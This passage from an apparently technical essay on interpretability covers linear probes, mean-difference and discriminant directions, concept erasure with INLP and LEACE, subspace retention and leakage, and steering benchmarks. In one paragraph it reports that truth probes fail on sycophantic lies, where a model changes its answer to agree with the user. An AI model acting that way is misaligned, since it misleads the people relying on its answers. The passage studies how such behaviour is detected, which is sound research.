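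Even a large and stable gap could come from combinations of ordinary features. Suppose one latent responds to deadlines in March and another to historical dates in March. If the model adds a vector for March to a vector for deadlines, an SAE can learn a latent for the combination, as with the French text about a dog. To show that the model has something specific to deadlines in March, a researcher would need to find an interaction component for that combination, as Houghton and colleagues did for words and grammatical classes.

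## What else does a probe's direction pick up?

A probe avoids the dictionary-size problem of sparse autoencoders, because the researcher chooses the concept in advance and training produces one direction for it. But the direction that best detects a concept usually differs from the direction in which the model's activations shift when the concept is present, and both can carry unrelated information.

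Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of two recording channels. The first picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best readout has weights (1, −1). But the signal appears only in the first channel, so its pattern is (1, 0). A surgeon who treated the weights as a map of the signal's location would look for it in both places.

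### The mean difference and the discriminant

Suppose we have activations with and without a concept. The *mean difference* is Δμ = μ₊ − μ₋, the gap between the two class means. The *discriminant direction* is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations around their own class means. It is the vector w that maximises

(wᵀΔμ)² / wᵀΣw,

the squared gap between the classes' average readouts divided by the variance of the readout within a class. The discriminant therefore gives up some signal to avoid directions in which activations vary for other reasons.

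Logistic regression, a common way to train linear probes, gives a direction similar to the linear discriminant's. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove that the two directions match, given unlimited data, when the classes are Gaussian clouds with the same covariance. If a finite dataset can be separated perfectly, which is nearly always possible with fewer examples than dimensions, unpenalised logistic regression instead approaches the separator with the widest margin.

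### A worked example

Let c be +1 if a request is about fraud and −1 if it isn't, and let u be +1 if the request mentions money and −1 if it doesn't. For each variable, the two values are equally common. The model represents c along a = (1, 0) and u along b = (0.6, 0.8), so the activation is h = ca + ub plus noise.

If c and u are independent, u averages zero in both classes, and the difference between the class means is 2a, which points exactly along the model's fraud direction. But projecting onto a gives c + 0.6u, because a and b overlap. With very little noise, the discriminant points along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to b, so projecting onto it gives 0.8c with no interference from u.

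The mean difference is better for steering because the probe's direction, (0.8, −0.6), equals 1.25a − 0.75b. Adding that direction to an activation increases "fraud" but also decreases "money".

Now suppose c and u have a correlation of 0.5. Then u averages +0.5 in fraud requests and −0.5 in the others, and the mean difference is proportional to m = a + 0.5b = (1.3, 0.4). If each coordinate has independent noise of variance σ², the discriminant is proportional to

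m − [0.75(b·m) / (σ² + 0.75)] b,

where 0.75 is the variance of u within a class and b·m is 1.1. As σ² approaches zero, this removes everything along b and gives (0.8, −0.6) again, up to scale. At σ² = 1 it removes only part.

| Method | Direction | Response to c | Response to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, independent | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Discriminant, independent, little noise | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
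| Mean difference, correlation 0.5 | (1.3, 0.4) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Discriminant, correlation 0.5, little noise | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Discriminant, correlation 0.5, noise variance 1 | (1.02, 0.02) | 1.02 | 0.63 |

The last direction would steer well because it is almost identical to a, but that similarity is a coincidence of the numbers. It is contaminated as a readout because it responds to money 62% as strongly as to fraud. When noise blurs c, information about u helps to guess it, so the contamination improves the probe on data with this correlation between c and u and makes it worse on data without it.

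Haufe and colleagues propose turning readout weights back into a pattern by multiplying them by the data's covariance. For the weights (0.8, −0.6), this gives a multiple of a if c and u are independent, but a multiple of a + 0.5b if their correlation is 0.5. The method recovers the mean difference, including any contamination from b.

### Directions with little variance

With real activations, researchers have to estimate Σ, and inverting it magnifies errors in directions where the activations barely vary. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse this for probes trained by least squares with a penalty λ on the squared weights. With n examples, the weight on a principal component v is

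cov(v, target) / (σᵥ² + λ/n),

where σᵥ² is the variance along v. For a yes-or-no target, λ = 0 gives the discriminant direction, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. Even a component unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance. Without a penalty, its typical weight is proportional to 1/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as the variance shrinks.

They trained such probes on 8,000 people's names to read birth years from Llama-2-7B. The unpenalised probe left 5% of the variance unexplained on its training names and 38% on new ones, compared with 27% and 28% for a penalised probe. They also copied one person's value along each direction into another person's activation. Copying along the unpenalised direction did not move the model's answer towards the first person's birth decade, while copying along the penalised one roughly halved the error.

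Testing on new data revealed the bad probe here, but it doesn't always do so. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unpenalised probe had about a tenth of the penalised probe's error on new sequences, yet changing activations along the unpenalised probe's directions had almost no effect on the model's output.

### Reading and writing directions can be almost perpendicular

Garg and colleagues prove that probes can read every feature correctly even when each probe's direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction along which the model writes that feature. Let e₁, …, eₘ, s and t be unit vectors, all nearly perpendicular to one another. Suppose the model writes feature i along eᵢ + rs, and a probe reads it along eᵢ + rt. The probe's inner product with its own feature's writing vector is about 1, and with any other feature's it is about 0, so every readout works. But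 the cosine between a feature's writing vector and its probe vector is only about 1/(1 + r²). For r = 3 this is 0.1, while the writing vectors of any two features have a cosine of about 0.9.

The vector s resembles a parent component that all members of a family share. The vector t is more artificial, because the activations hardly vary along it and including it does not improve the probe. Without t, the cosine in this example would be 0.32. Unpenalised probes can nevertheless contain such useless parts. In the small transformer that Emneby and colleagues studied, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight.

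The two directions can't diverge this far if the vectors are short. Garg and colleagues show that if no reading or writing vector is longer than γ, and readouts must be accurate to within ε, the cosine between the two directions is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With r = 3, γ² is about 10 and the minimum cosine is about 0.1, so the directions in their construction are nearly as far apart as the bound allows. If all the vectors have length 1, the reading and writing directions converge as the error approaches zero.

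### The choice of negatives

For a family, the probe's direction depends heavily on the examples that count as "not this category". Suppose each month adds a shared vector p plus its own offset d_k, the twelve offsets sum to zero, and texts without a month add neither. If a share q of the negatives for "March" are texts about other months, the mean difference is

(1 − q)p + (1 + q/11)d_March.

With q = 0, all twelve probes contain p in full, which helps to distinguish March from text about other subjects but not from April. If p is as long as each offset and the offsets form a regular simplex, any two probes have a cosine of 0.45. With q = 1, p disappears and the cosine is −0.09. Few passages in ordinary text name a month, so "March against everything else" is close to q = 0. The 55 harm probes of Shah and colleagues have q = 0 because they were trained only against harmless text.

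The choice of negatives also affects the angle between the "true" and "false" directions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the "is true" and "is false" directions of multi-class probes, averaged over 16 models, are not exact opposites. It concludes that models represent truth and falsehood as related concepts rather than polar opposites. With only two classes, the differences between class means would be exact opposites in any model. If statements that are neither true nor false form a third class, and the three class means are equally far apart, the cosine between the two directions is −0.5.

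A shared component can also weaken edits. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2024), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, compared ways of finding directions for categories such as "located in France". In Llama 2 7B, directions found by averaging a category's activations classified nearly as well as those from a support vector machine (70% against 73%), but edits with them succeeded less often (55% against 69%). Like Sakata and colleagues, Chanin and colleagues edited activations with the difference between two unit vectors. If two averaged directions have a cosine of 0.9 because of a shared component, their difference has a length of 0.45, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular directions. The edits were scaled by a fixed factor, so a shorter difference made a smaller edit, which may explain part of the gap.

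Probes for rare categories are especially prone to contamination. In the penalised formula, a small n increases λ/n and moves the probe towards the mean difference, which includes whatever tends to accompany the category. A model may also give a rare category a shorter writing vector. If fraud's writing vector had length 0.3 in the worked example, with the same correlation and a noise variance of 1, the discriminant would respond about three times as strongly to money as to fraud, so the "fraud" probe would mostly detect money.

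### Birth years and population

In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry between numerical attributes. Birth year and the year a person started working have a correlation of 0.98 in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A probe trained on the year people started working predicted birth years better than the probe trained on birth years did.

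To separate the two, they used partial correlation, which measures how closely a probe's prediction follows one attribute once the other is held fixed. They call the result *fidelity* for the attribute on which they trained the probe and *contamination* for the other. Their approximate results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Probe trained on | Fidelity | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Above 0.3 | Below 0.2, from start of work |
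| Start of work | Below 0.2 | Above 0.4, from birth year |
| Population | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3, from area |
| Area | Below 0.6 | Above 0.4, from population |

Takagi and colleagues suggest that well-known attributes dominate and that the model's memory of minor ones is mixed with them. This fits the example of the faint concept, but the figures for people are sensitive to small changes in correlation. When two attributes correlate at 0.98 with each other, a prediction that correlates at 0.85 with both has a partial correlation of 0.16 with each. If its correlation with one attribute rises to 0.87, its partial correlation with that attribute more than doubles, to 0.35. Area and population correlate at only 0.57, so their asymmetry is more trustworthy.

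The contamination may have another explanation. The researchers measured it by applying each probe to prompts that asked about the other attribute. If the model stores "the year that answers this question" along one direction, a start-of-work probe will read birth years from questions about birth, even if the model keeps the two facts separate.

### Controls

**Random labels.** In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each distinct word a random part of speech, the same one wherever it appeared, and trained probes to predict it. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The neural network's accuracy on real labels is therefore much weaker evidence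 about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any assignment of labels to words.

The random-label control detects memorisation, but a probe that picks up a nuisance feature can still pass it easily, because that feature is real information in the activation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control is unlike language, because under the control "love" can be labelled a noun or a verb but never both, and the best solution is pure memorisation. Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74% on random labels, although other tests suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe, and not the representation, can explain success on random labels.

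**Shuffling labels within items.** A researcher can instead shuffle the real noun and verb labels among the occurrences of each word, such as "walk". This preserves how often each word is a verb, so a probe that relies only on the word's identity does no worse on the shuffled labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Success depends partly on an activation's position in the reasoning, so the researchers shuffled labels within each position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. However, shuffling cannot reveal a nuisance that varies with the label within an item, such as the word "to" before verb uses of "walk".

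**Held-out contexts.** Testing a probe on new templates or topics can reveal that it relies on a feature of the training prompts, but only if that feature's correlation with the label changes in the new contexts. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, then tested them on true and false statements. The probes were accurate on translations of Spanish words, where likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95, and worse than chance on some datasets where the two are negatively correlated. A researcher who tested only on the translations could have mistaken a likelihood probe for a truth probe.

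Pairing a true statement with a matched negative, such as "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Japan", removes differences in topic and sentence structure. But the two statements still differ in more than truth, because "Paris" is more closely associated with "France" than with "Japan". With mutually exclusive categories, a matched pair can only give the difference between two members, such as March and April.

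The most direct solution is to balance the examples so that the nuisance is equally common with and without the concept. In the worked example, this makes the correlation zero, and the mean difference points along a. Marks and Tegmark came close to this balance by combining statements about cities with their negations. The correlation between truth and likelihood is 0.85 for the original statements and −0.63 for the negations. It is negative for the negations because the likely ending tends to make them false, as "France" does after "Paris is not in".

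Balancing works only for nuisances that someone has thought of, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twelve months and five yes-or-no nuisances give 384. Balancing a parent concept against its child is impossible because, for example, every dog is an animal. Balancing also doesn't remove interference from overlapping directions, so reading along direction a still gives c + 0.6u.

### Truth directions since 2023

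Marks and Tegmark made mean-difference probes prominent in the study of language models. They trained probes on simple true and false statements, then moved activations along each probe's direction to make the model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model treats false statements just as it treats true ones, or the reverse. In Llama-2-13B, logistic regression probes trained on statements about cities scored 0.13 for false to true and 0.19 for true to false. Mean-difference probes scored 0.77 and 0.90, although both methods classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the gap between the two methods' effects was much smaller and sometimes reversed.

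A direction can change a model's judgements of truth without isolating truth. In the 13B model, the mean difference between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 for changing these judgements, although it was poor at classifying statements as true or false.

Later papers disagree about how general these directions are. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), both logistic and mean-difference probes were about 70% accurate on new tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that, in capable models, probes trained on simple statements generalise well to logical transformations and question answering. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the directions for seven datasets were nearly perpendicular, and that probes transferred poorly between them even when trained on mixtures of tasks.

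Some of the failures depend on the layer where the probe is trained. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this type, but in layers 4–10 they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. A direction whose meaning reverses with "not" dominated these early layers, and a general truth direction overtook it by the middle of the model. For arithmetic statements, probes could detect truth only in later layers.

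In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and specific truth directions coexist. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as empirical or ethical, worked well on the other four. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements went against what the user expected. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them.

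They also found that the ordinary cosine between two probes is a poor guide to transfer, explaining only 56% of the variation in how well one works on the other's data. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data,

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

explained 98%. This is less remarkable than it seems, because the formula is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. But it does mean that perpendicular probes are weak evidence for separate concepts, since they may differ mainly in directions where activations hardly vary. The failures of transfer are stronger evidence.

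Co-occurrence may explain why a general truth direction exists. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements appeared with other true ones and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false along a direction, which helped it predict later tokens. Different kinds of truth could share a direction because they occur together in text, as members of other concept families do.

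## How can one test that directions hold a whole family and nothing else?

Two ways of erasing a concept from a model's activations give very different counts of its directions. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) ran 35 rounds of erasure before a linear classifier could no longer separate "male" words from "female" ones in a set of word vectors, and they used 300 classifiers for gender in BERT. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) erased gender from BERT's activations by removing one dimension.

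### Many rounds or one step

The 2020 method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to read the concept, then removes the classifier's weight vector w from every activation:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

It trains a new classifier on what remains, removes the directions of that classifier's weights too, and repeats this until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common category. A classifier for K categories has K weight vectors, so each round can remove up to K dimensions.

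LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) starts from a theorem that no linear readout can predict the category better than a constant guess if and only if every category has the same mean activation. Equal means guarantee this for any convex loss, such as the one logistic regression uses, because a linear readout's average loss on a category's activations is at least its loss on their mean. If the means are equal, the readout gives the same output at each of them, so always guessing that output does at least as well as the readout.

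To erase a concept from the data, it is therefore enough to make the class means equal, which takes at most K−1 dimensions and so only one for two categories. Many linear maps would do this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least in mean square. For two categories with mean difference Δμ, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − [d·(h − μ) / d·Δμ] Δμ, with d = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the activations. The vector d points along the discriminant direction. LEACE thus reads the concept with the discriminant and subtracts it along the mean difference.

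INLP needs extra rounds because it subtracts along the same vector it uses to read the concept. A good probe tilts away from the difference between the class means to avoid other sources of variation. Subtracting along the probe therefore leaves the part of that difference that is perpendicular to the probe, and the next classifier finds it.

The earlier example shows how INLP and LEACE differ. A request adds c = ±1 along a = (1, 0) for fraud and an independent u = ±1 along b = (0.6, 0.8) for money, and the best noiseless probe for fraud points along (0.8, −0.6). After INLP removes that direction, only the coordinate along b remains, with value 0.6c + u. The two fraud classes still differ by 1.2 on average, and a threshold at 1 identifies c correctly in three of the four combinations of c and u. A second round therefore removes this coordinate too, which erases money along with fraud. LEACE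 subtracts exactly ca in one step and leaves ub unchanged.

The number of rounds INLP needs depends on the mismatch between the probe directions and the difference in class means, not on the number of redundant copies. In the earlier example, two noisy coordinates both separate verbs from nouns. If the noise is equally strong in both, the best probe points along (1, 1), which is also the direction of the mean difference, and INLP erases both copies in one round. If the noise variances are 1 and 4, the probe puts more weight on the cleaner coordinate, and the first round leaves about half of the mean difference in place.

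The word vectors give another reason to doubt that gender had dozens of directions. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words as male or female by projecting them onto a single direction, "he" minus "she", so one coordinate determined the labels. The later rounds of INLP removed other directions that correlated with it. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) got similar protection on this task from a single projection along the mean difference, which disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less than INLP's 35 rounds did.

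The gap is just as large for a bigger family. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of INLP, which removed 360 dimensions and still left a classifier better than chance, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Neither number measures how many directions the model uses. LEACE's 17 is one less than the number of labels, and would be the same for any model whose class means are in general position.

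### What equal means leave behind

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank categories whose means are equal. The guarantee of "no linear readout" comes from a theorem about convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a score is always 0 for one category, while for the other it is −1 three times out of four and +3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies 87.5% of a balanced sample correctly.

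Nonlinear readouts can also survive. After 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network still recovered the gender label of words with 85% accuracy.

The most important gap for counting directions is that the class means need to be equal only over the whole dataset, so they can still differ within a subset. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be unreadable across all biographies but readable among those of nurses. Category and context interact here as they did in the earlier example of X and Y in two contexts. In that example, LEACE removes the horizontal axis, where the class means differ, but leaves the vertical axis, which holds the interaction. Houghton and colleagues used within-word probes to find part of speech from this kind of interaction after the common class direction was gone.

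LEACE removes all redundant copies at once but can leave every extra dimension in place, so it is useful for telling the two apart, as long as one then trains new probes within each context.

### Retention, leakage, purity and collateral damage

A subspace that stands for a family should contain everything about the family and nothing about other families. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measure both properties. They divide each activation into the part inside the estimated subspace and the part outside, then train linear probes on each part. For a subspace of professions, with gender as the other family, the measures are:

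| Measure | What it records | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for profession inside | Same as for the whole activation |
| Leakage | Accuracy for profession outside | Same as guessing the most common profession |
| Purity | Error rate for gender inside | Same as guessing the most common gender |
| Collateral damage | Error rate for gender outside | Same as for the whole activation |

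The paper calls collateral damage "interference", which has another meaning in work on superposition.

Naowarat and colleagues compare five ways of estimating the subspace. Two use directions that separate the categories well, taken from the weights of a logistic regression or a linear discriminant analysis. A third uses the principal components of the class means, and a fourth uses the covariance between activations and labels, which depends on the same means. The fifth is LEACE. They use a random subspace as a baseline.

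They also divide the data into three parts, one to estimate the subspace, one to train the probes and one to test them. Earlier erasure papers often used the same data to estimate the subspace and train the probes, in which case LEACE has no leakage by construction. Using separate data tests whether the subspace works on examples that were not used to estimate it.

### Professions and gender in BERT

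The BERT experiment uses short biographies labelled with 28 professions and two genders. All figures are percentages.

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| *Gender, ideal* | *99.1* | *53.5* | *70.0* | *25.3* |
| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
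| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| *Profession, ideal* | *74.7* | *30.0* | *46.5* | *0.9* |

Logistic regression and LEACE both find subspaces that retain the family, but only LEACE leaves little of it in the other dimensions. With logistic regression, a probe can predict gender almost as well from the dimensions outside the subspace as from the whole activation. More than one subspace can therefore retain a family, and a researcher who studies the family's shape in one may find a different shape in another. This also applies to the small part-of-speech subspaces of Hernandez and Andreas.

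LEACE combines the strengths of two other estimators. It matches linear discriminant analysis exactly on retention and purity for professions, and it matches the covariance method on leakage. This follows from its formula, since LEACE reads along discriminants and subtracts along differences between class means.

A subspace can also score well because the test is easy. The gender subspace has ideal purity, but it has only one dimension, which could hardly identify 28 professions anyway. The profession subspace is a harder test, and LEACE fails it. A probe still identifies gender 73% of the time inside the LEACE subspace, and erasing that subspace raises the error rate for gender from about 1% to 15%. Erasing the logistic regression subspace causes no such damage, but it leaves most of the information about professions in place.

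Some of this overlap comes from the data. Professions differ in their share of women, so their class means also differ along gender. Equalising the means therefore removes some gender information, even if the model represents profession and gender in perpendicular directions. Balancing gender within each profession before estimating the subspace would show how much overlap remains.

### Speakers and sounds in HuBERT

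Months form a closed family, but new professions, animals and kinds of harm can always appear. Naowarat and colleagues tested this harder case in HuBERT, a speech model, using 39 phones (speech sounds) as one family and speaker identities as another. They estimated the speaker subspace from 40 people and tested it on 40 others.

The subspace did not transfer well to new speakers. With LEACE, a probe inside the 40-dimensional speaker subspace identified 49% of them correctly, a probe on everything outside it identified 54%, and a probe on the whole activation identified 80%. When the same speakers were used for both the subspace and the probes, retention was close to ideal and leakage fell to chance. The directions had captured differences among those 40 people rather than among speakers in general.

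Estimating the subspace from 1,172 people helped a little. Widening it helped more, at a cost:

| Dimensions, of 768 | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage | Purity (phone error inside) | Collateral damage (phone error outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

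At 700 dimensions, the subspace holds almost all the speaker information, but a probe limited to it also identifies 86% of phones. This does not show that the model mixes speakers with phones, because a subspace of 500 or 700 dimensions will contain phone information almost whatever directions it includes. Even a random subspace of about 40 dimensions can identify 58% of phones. Tests of purity, like tests of retention, therefore need a random subspace of the same width for comparison.

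We learn more from the phone information outside the subspace. Removing 500 speaker dimensions raises the phone error only from about 12% to 17%, so the remaining 268 dimensions are nearly enough to identify phones. Many directions inside the wide subspace must therefore hold phone information that is also available outside it.

The K−1 limit depends on K, the number of categories sampled. The means for 40 speakers can differ along at most 39 dimensions, however many dimensions the model uses for voices. A researcher who samples 40 animals and finds a 39-dimensional subspace should therefore test it on animals left out of the sample.

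### Generating from a recovered region

Probes test whether information is available, but a region that stands for "animals" should also make a model write about many kinds of animals. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark based on this idea, which compares ten methods on six families (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

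The researchers collected activations just before a member of the family should appear, such as before "Egypt" in a sentence about the country with the Great Pyramid. Most methods then fit an affine subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin. Each point in it has the form Lq + b, where the columns of L are the recovered directions, q gives the coordinates along them, and b is the average activation for the family.

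To test a region, the researchers draw random coordinates, compute the corresponding point s, and mix it into the activation while the model answers an ordinary instruction:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs.

The strength α decreases as the answer proceeds. They draw 30 points for each of five test prompts, and another language model scores the answers. The benchmark has two main requirements:

- *Exclusivity.* Every point should produce the right family. A concept score from 0 to 2 records whether the answer clearly mentions an animal, say.
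- *Completeness.* The points together should cover the family. A diversity score from 0 to 2 measures how evenly the answers spread over individual animals and over groups such as birds and fish.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of these two and of scores for fluency and for following the instruction, so a low value on any one pulls it down. For Gemma-3-1B, the averages over all the families were:

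| Method | Overall score, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| One direction, trained for steering | 0.68 |
| Asking for the family in the prompt | 0.98 |
| Latents from a sparse autoencoder | 0.99 |
| One direction, difference of means | 1.04 |
| Random points around the family's mean | 1.39 |
| One component of a mixture of Gaussians | 1.40 |
| Five kinds of affine subspace | 1.54–1.59 |

Affine subspaces clearly beat single directions, but they also pass through the family's mean, while the single directions pass through the origin. When Appapogu and colleagues moved the same subspaces to the origin, scores dropped in all four models. Random points around the mean, chosen without any recovered directions, scored close to the affine subspaces in Gemma-3-1B but much worse in the other three models. Passing through the mean thus explains much of the gain, and how much the directions contribute varies by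 model.

The separate scores for Gemma-3-1B support this. The concept score rises from 0.63 with the mean-difference direction to 1.64 with the best affine method, while diversity rises only from 1.42 to 1.53. The affine subspaces' gain therefore comes mostly from being better at producing an animal at all.

The researchers tested curved regions on the days of the week by fitting a spline, a smooth closed curve, through the seven class means. The spline scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, higher than any other method. It did about as well as the best affine subspaces in Qwen-3.5-4B and worse than them in Llama-3.1-8B, and its scores fell when the researchers left some days out of the fit. Asking for the family in the prompt beat the other methods on larger models in most comparisons, so recovered regions are not yet the best way to control what these models write about.

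### Why flat scores do not count directions

The affine methods scored about the same with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 directions (1, 2 or 4 for the days). This number, the rank, is a setting of the recovery method, and the score can stay flat for several reasons unrelated to how many directions the model uses. The flat scores therefore don't show that one direction is enough to represent the animals.

The offset alone moves the model towards animals. The original activation still contributes (1 − α)h, so different prompts can lead to different animals even if the added point is the same. Later layers then determine the particular animal from all the available information about the sentence. Diversity can therefore be high even if the recovered directions don't specify which animal to mention.

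The test also doesn't check whether a researcher can produce a particular animal. Suppose a model used 30 directions for animals and a method recovered only one. Random points along that line might still produce dogs, owls and sharks, but a researcher could not use the line to select "owl" without changing anything else. Trying to produce named members one at a time would test whether the region contains the information that distinguishes them. Engels and colleagues did this for weekdays when they moved an activation to Friday's point on the circle.

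Producing a new member of a family is much easier than telling new members apart. Regions for animals often produced animals that were missing from the training data (about 70 mentions for the best methods in Gemma-3-1B), but HuBERT's speaker subspace did badly with new speakers.

### Steering does not prove reliance

Successful steering shows that a direction is sufficient to change the output, but not that the model normally uses it. Suppose a later layer reads the sum of two coordinates, x₁ + x₂. In ordinary text, x₁ carries the category and x₂ is always zero. Adding 5 to x₂ changes the output exactly as adding 5 to x₁ would, even though x₂ never affects the output in ordinary text.

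Failed steering is equally weak evidence. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a nonlinear probe could read five families of facts at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, but steering had no effect there. Steering worked at layer 22, where the directions lined up with the model's output.

The natural check is to remove the direction and see whether the behaviour persists. In the toy example, setting x₂ to zero changes nothing, which is the right answer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies this check to a fitted direction that makes a model's responses derail. At every layer, it replaces h with h − (h·v)v, where v is the unit direction, and does the same with a random direction. Removing the random direction changed the wording of most responses but not whether they derailed. Removing the fitted direction prevented most derailments, though 9 of 50 responses still derailed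 in one half of the data and 5 of 50 in the other. Directions fitted separately on the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, so the result did not depend on a single chance fit.

This check has a serious flaw when several directions carry the same information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks to track a changing state, such as whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed a probe's direction, a newly trained probe was as accurate as the original in every case checked. The same was true when Jiang removed all K−1 dimensions of the probe's weights.

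The effect on the network's own accuracy was therefore impossible to interpret. For nested brackets, removing one direction lowered a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, although the information was still there. For bits and permutations, it lowered every network's accuracy by less than 5%, which could be mistaken for proof that the networks didn't need the information. Jiang then used INLP to remove directions until probes failed or the budget ran out. In nine of the ten combinations of task and network for bits and permutations, the networks lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance. They lost at most 4% when random subspaces of the same size were removed.

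In Jiang's explanation, the representation stores the target twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. One LEACE step along (1, 1) would erase both copies. INLP is much less selective, and in most of these experiments at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions in a 128-dimensional layer. The random subspaces control for the number of dimensions removed, but not for other useful information along the probes' directions. A cleaner test would remove the class-mean subspace first, and remove more only if new probes still succeed.

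The choice of erasure method can change the layer at which a family seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. They also applied LEACE at every layer in turn, so that later layers could not rebuild what earlier erasures had removed. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure of the same rank left it at 0.69. A similar method that does not account for correlations between dimensions raised it to 3.24.

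This is strong evidence that the model relies on something in those 17 dimensions, but it may overstate the role of part of speech itself. In Pythia 12B, LEACE raised the loss to 3.20, higher than the 2.66 a predictor would get from word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use the topic to predict words, so the erasure must have disrupted more than its target.

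How much an edit changes a probe's output is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks sparse-autoencoder latents by their importance to a truth probe and, separately, to the model's true-or-false answers. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, although it shifted the probe's output almost five times as much. Removing random latents flipped 1%. Most flips went from "true" to "false" regardless of the facts, so even the latents on both lists influenced the answer without making it more accurate.

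### A protocol for counting a family's directions

The following protocol combines these tests. It uses the twelve months in five contexts, such as deadlines, weather reports and biographies. The class means can span up to 11 dimensions, and the interactions between month and context can span up to 44 more.

1. **Balance the passages.** Collect the same number for every month in every context, at least 72 for each of the 60 combinations. Divide them into three sets, for estimating subspaces, training probes and testing. This leaves 24 per combination in each set, as many as Houghton and colleagues had in the artificial data where their method was accurate. Keep a sixth context aside for a final check.

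2. **Count the dimensions of the class means.** Split the estimation set into random halves and compute the centred means in each. Count only directions along which the months differ in the same way in both halves, since noise alone would give 11.

3. **Look for a smaller subspace.** For each r from 1 to 11, keep the r strongest of these directions and train a probe to distinguish all twelve months inside the subspace. Then erase the subspace and train a new probe outside it. High retention shows only that r dimensions are sufficient. To conclude that the class means use no more than r dimensions, leakage must also fall to the level of guessing.

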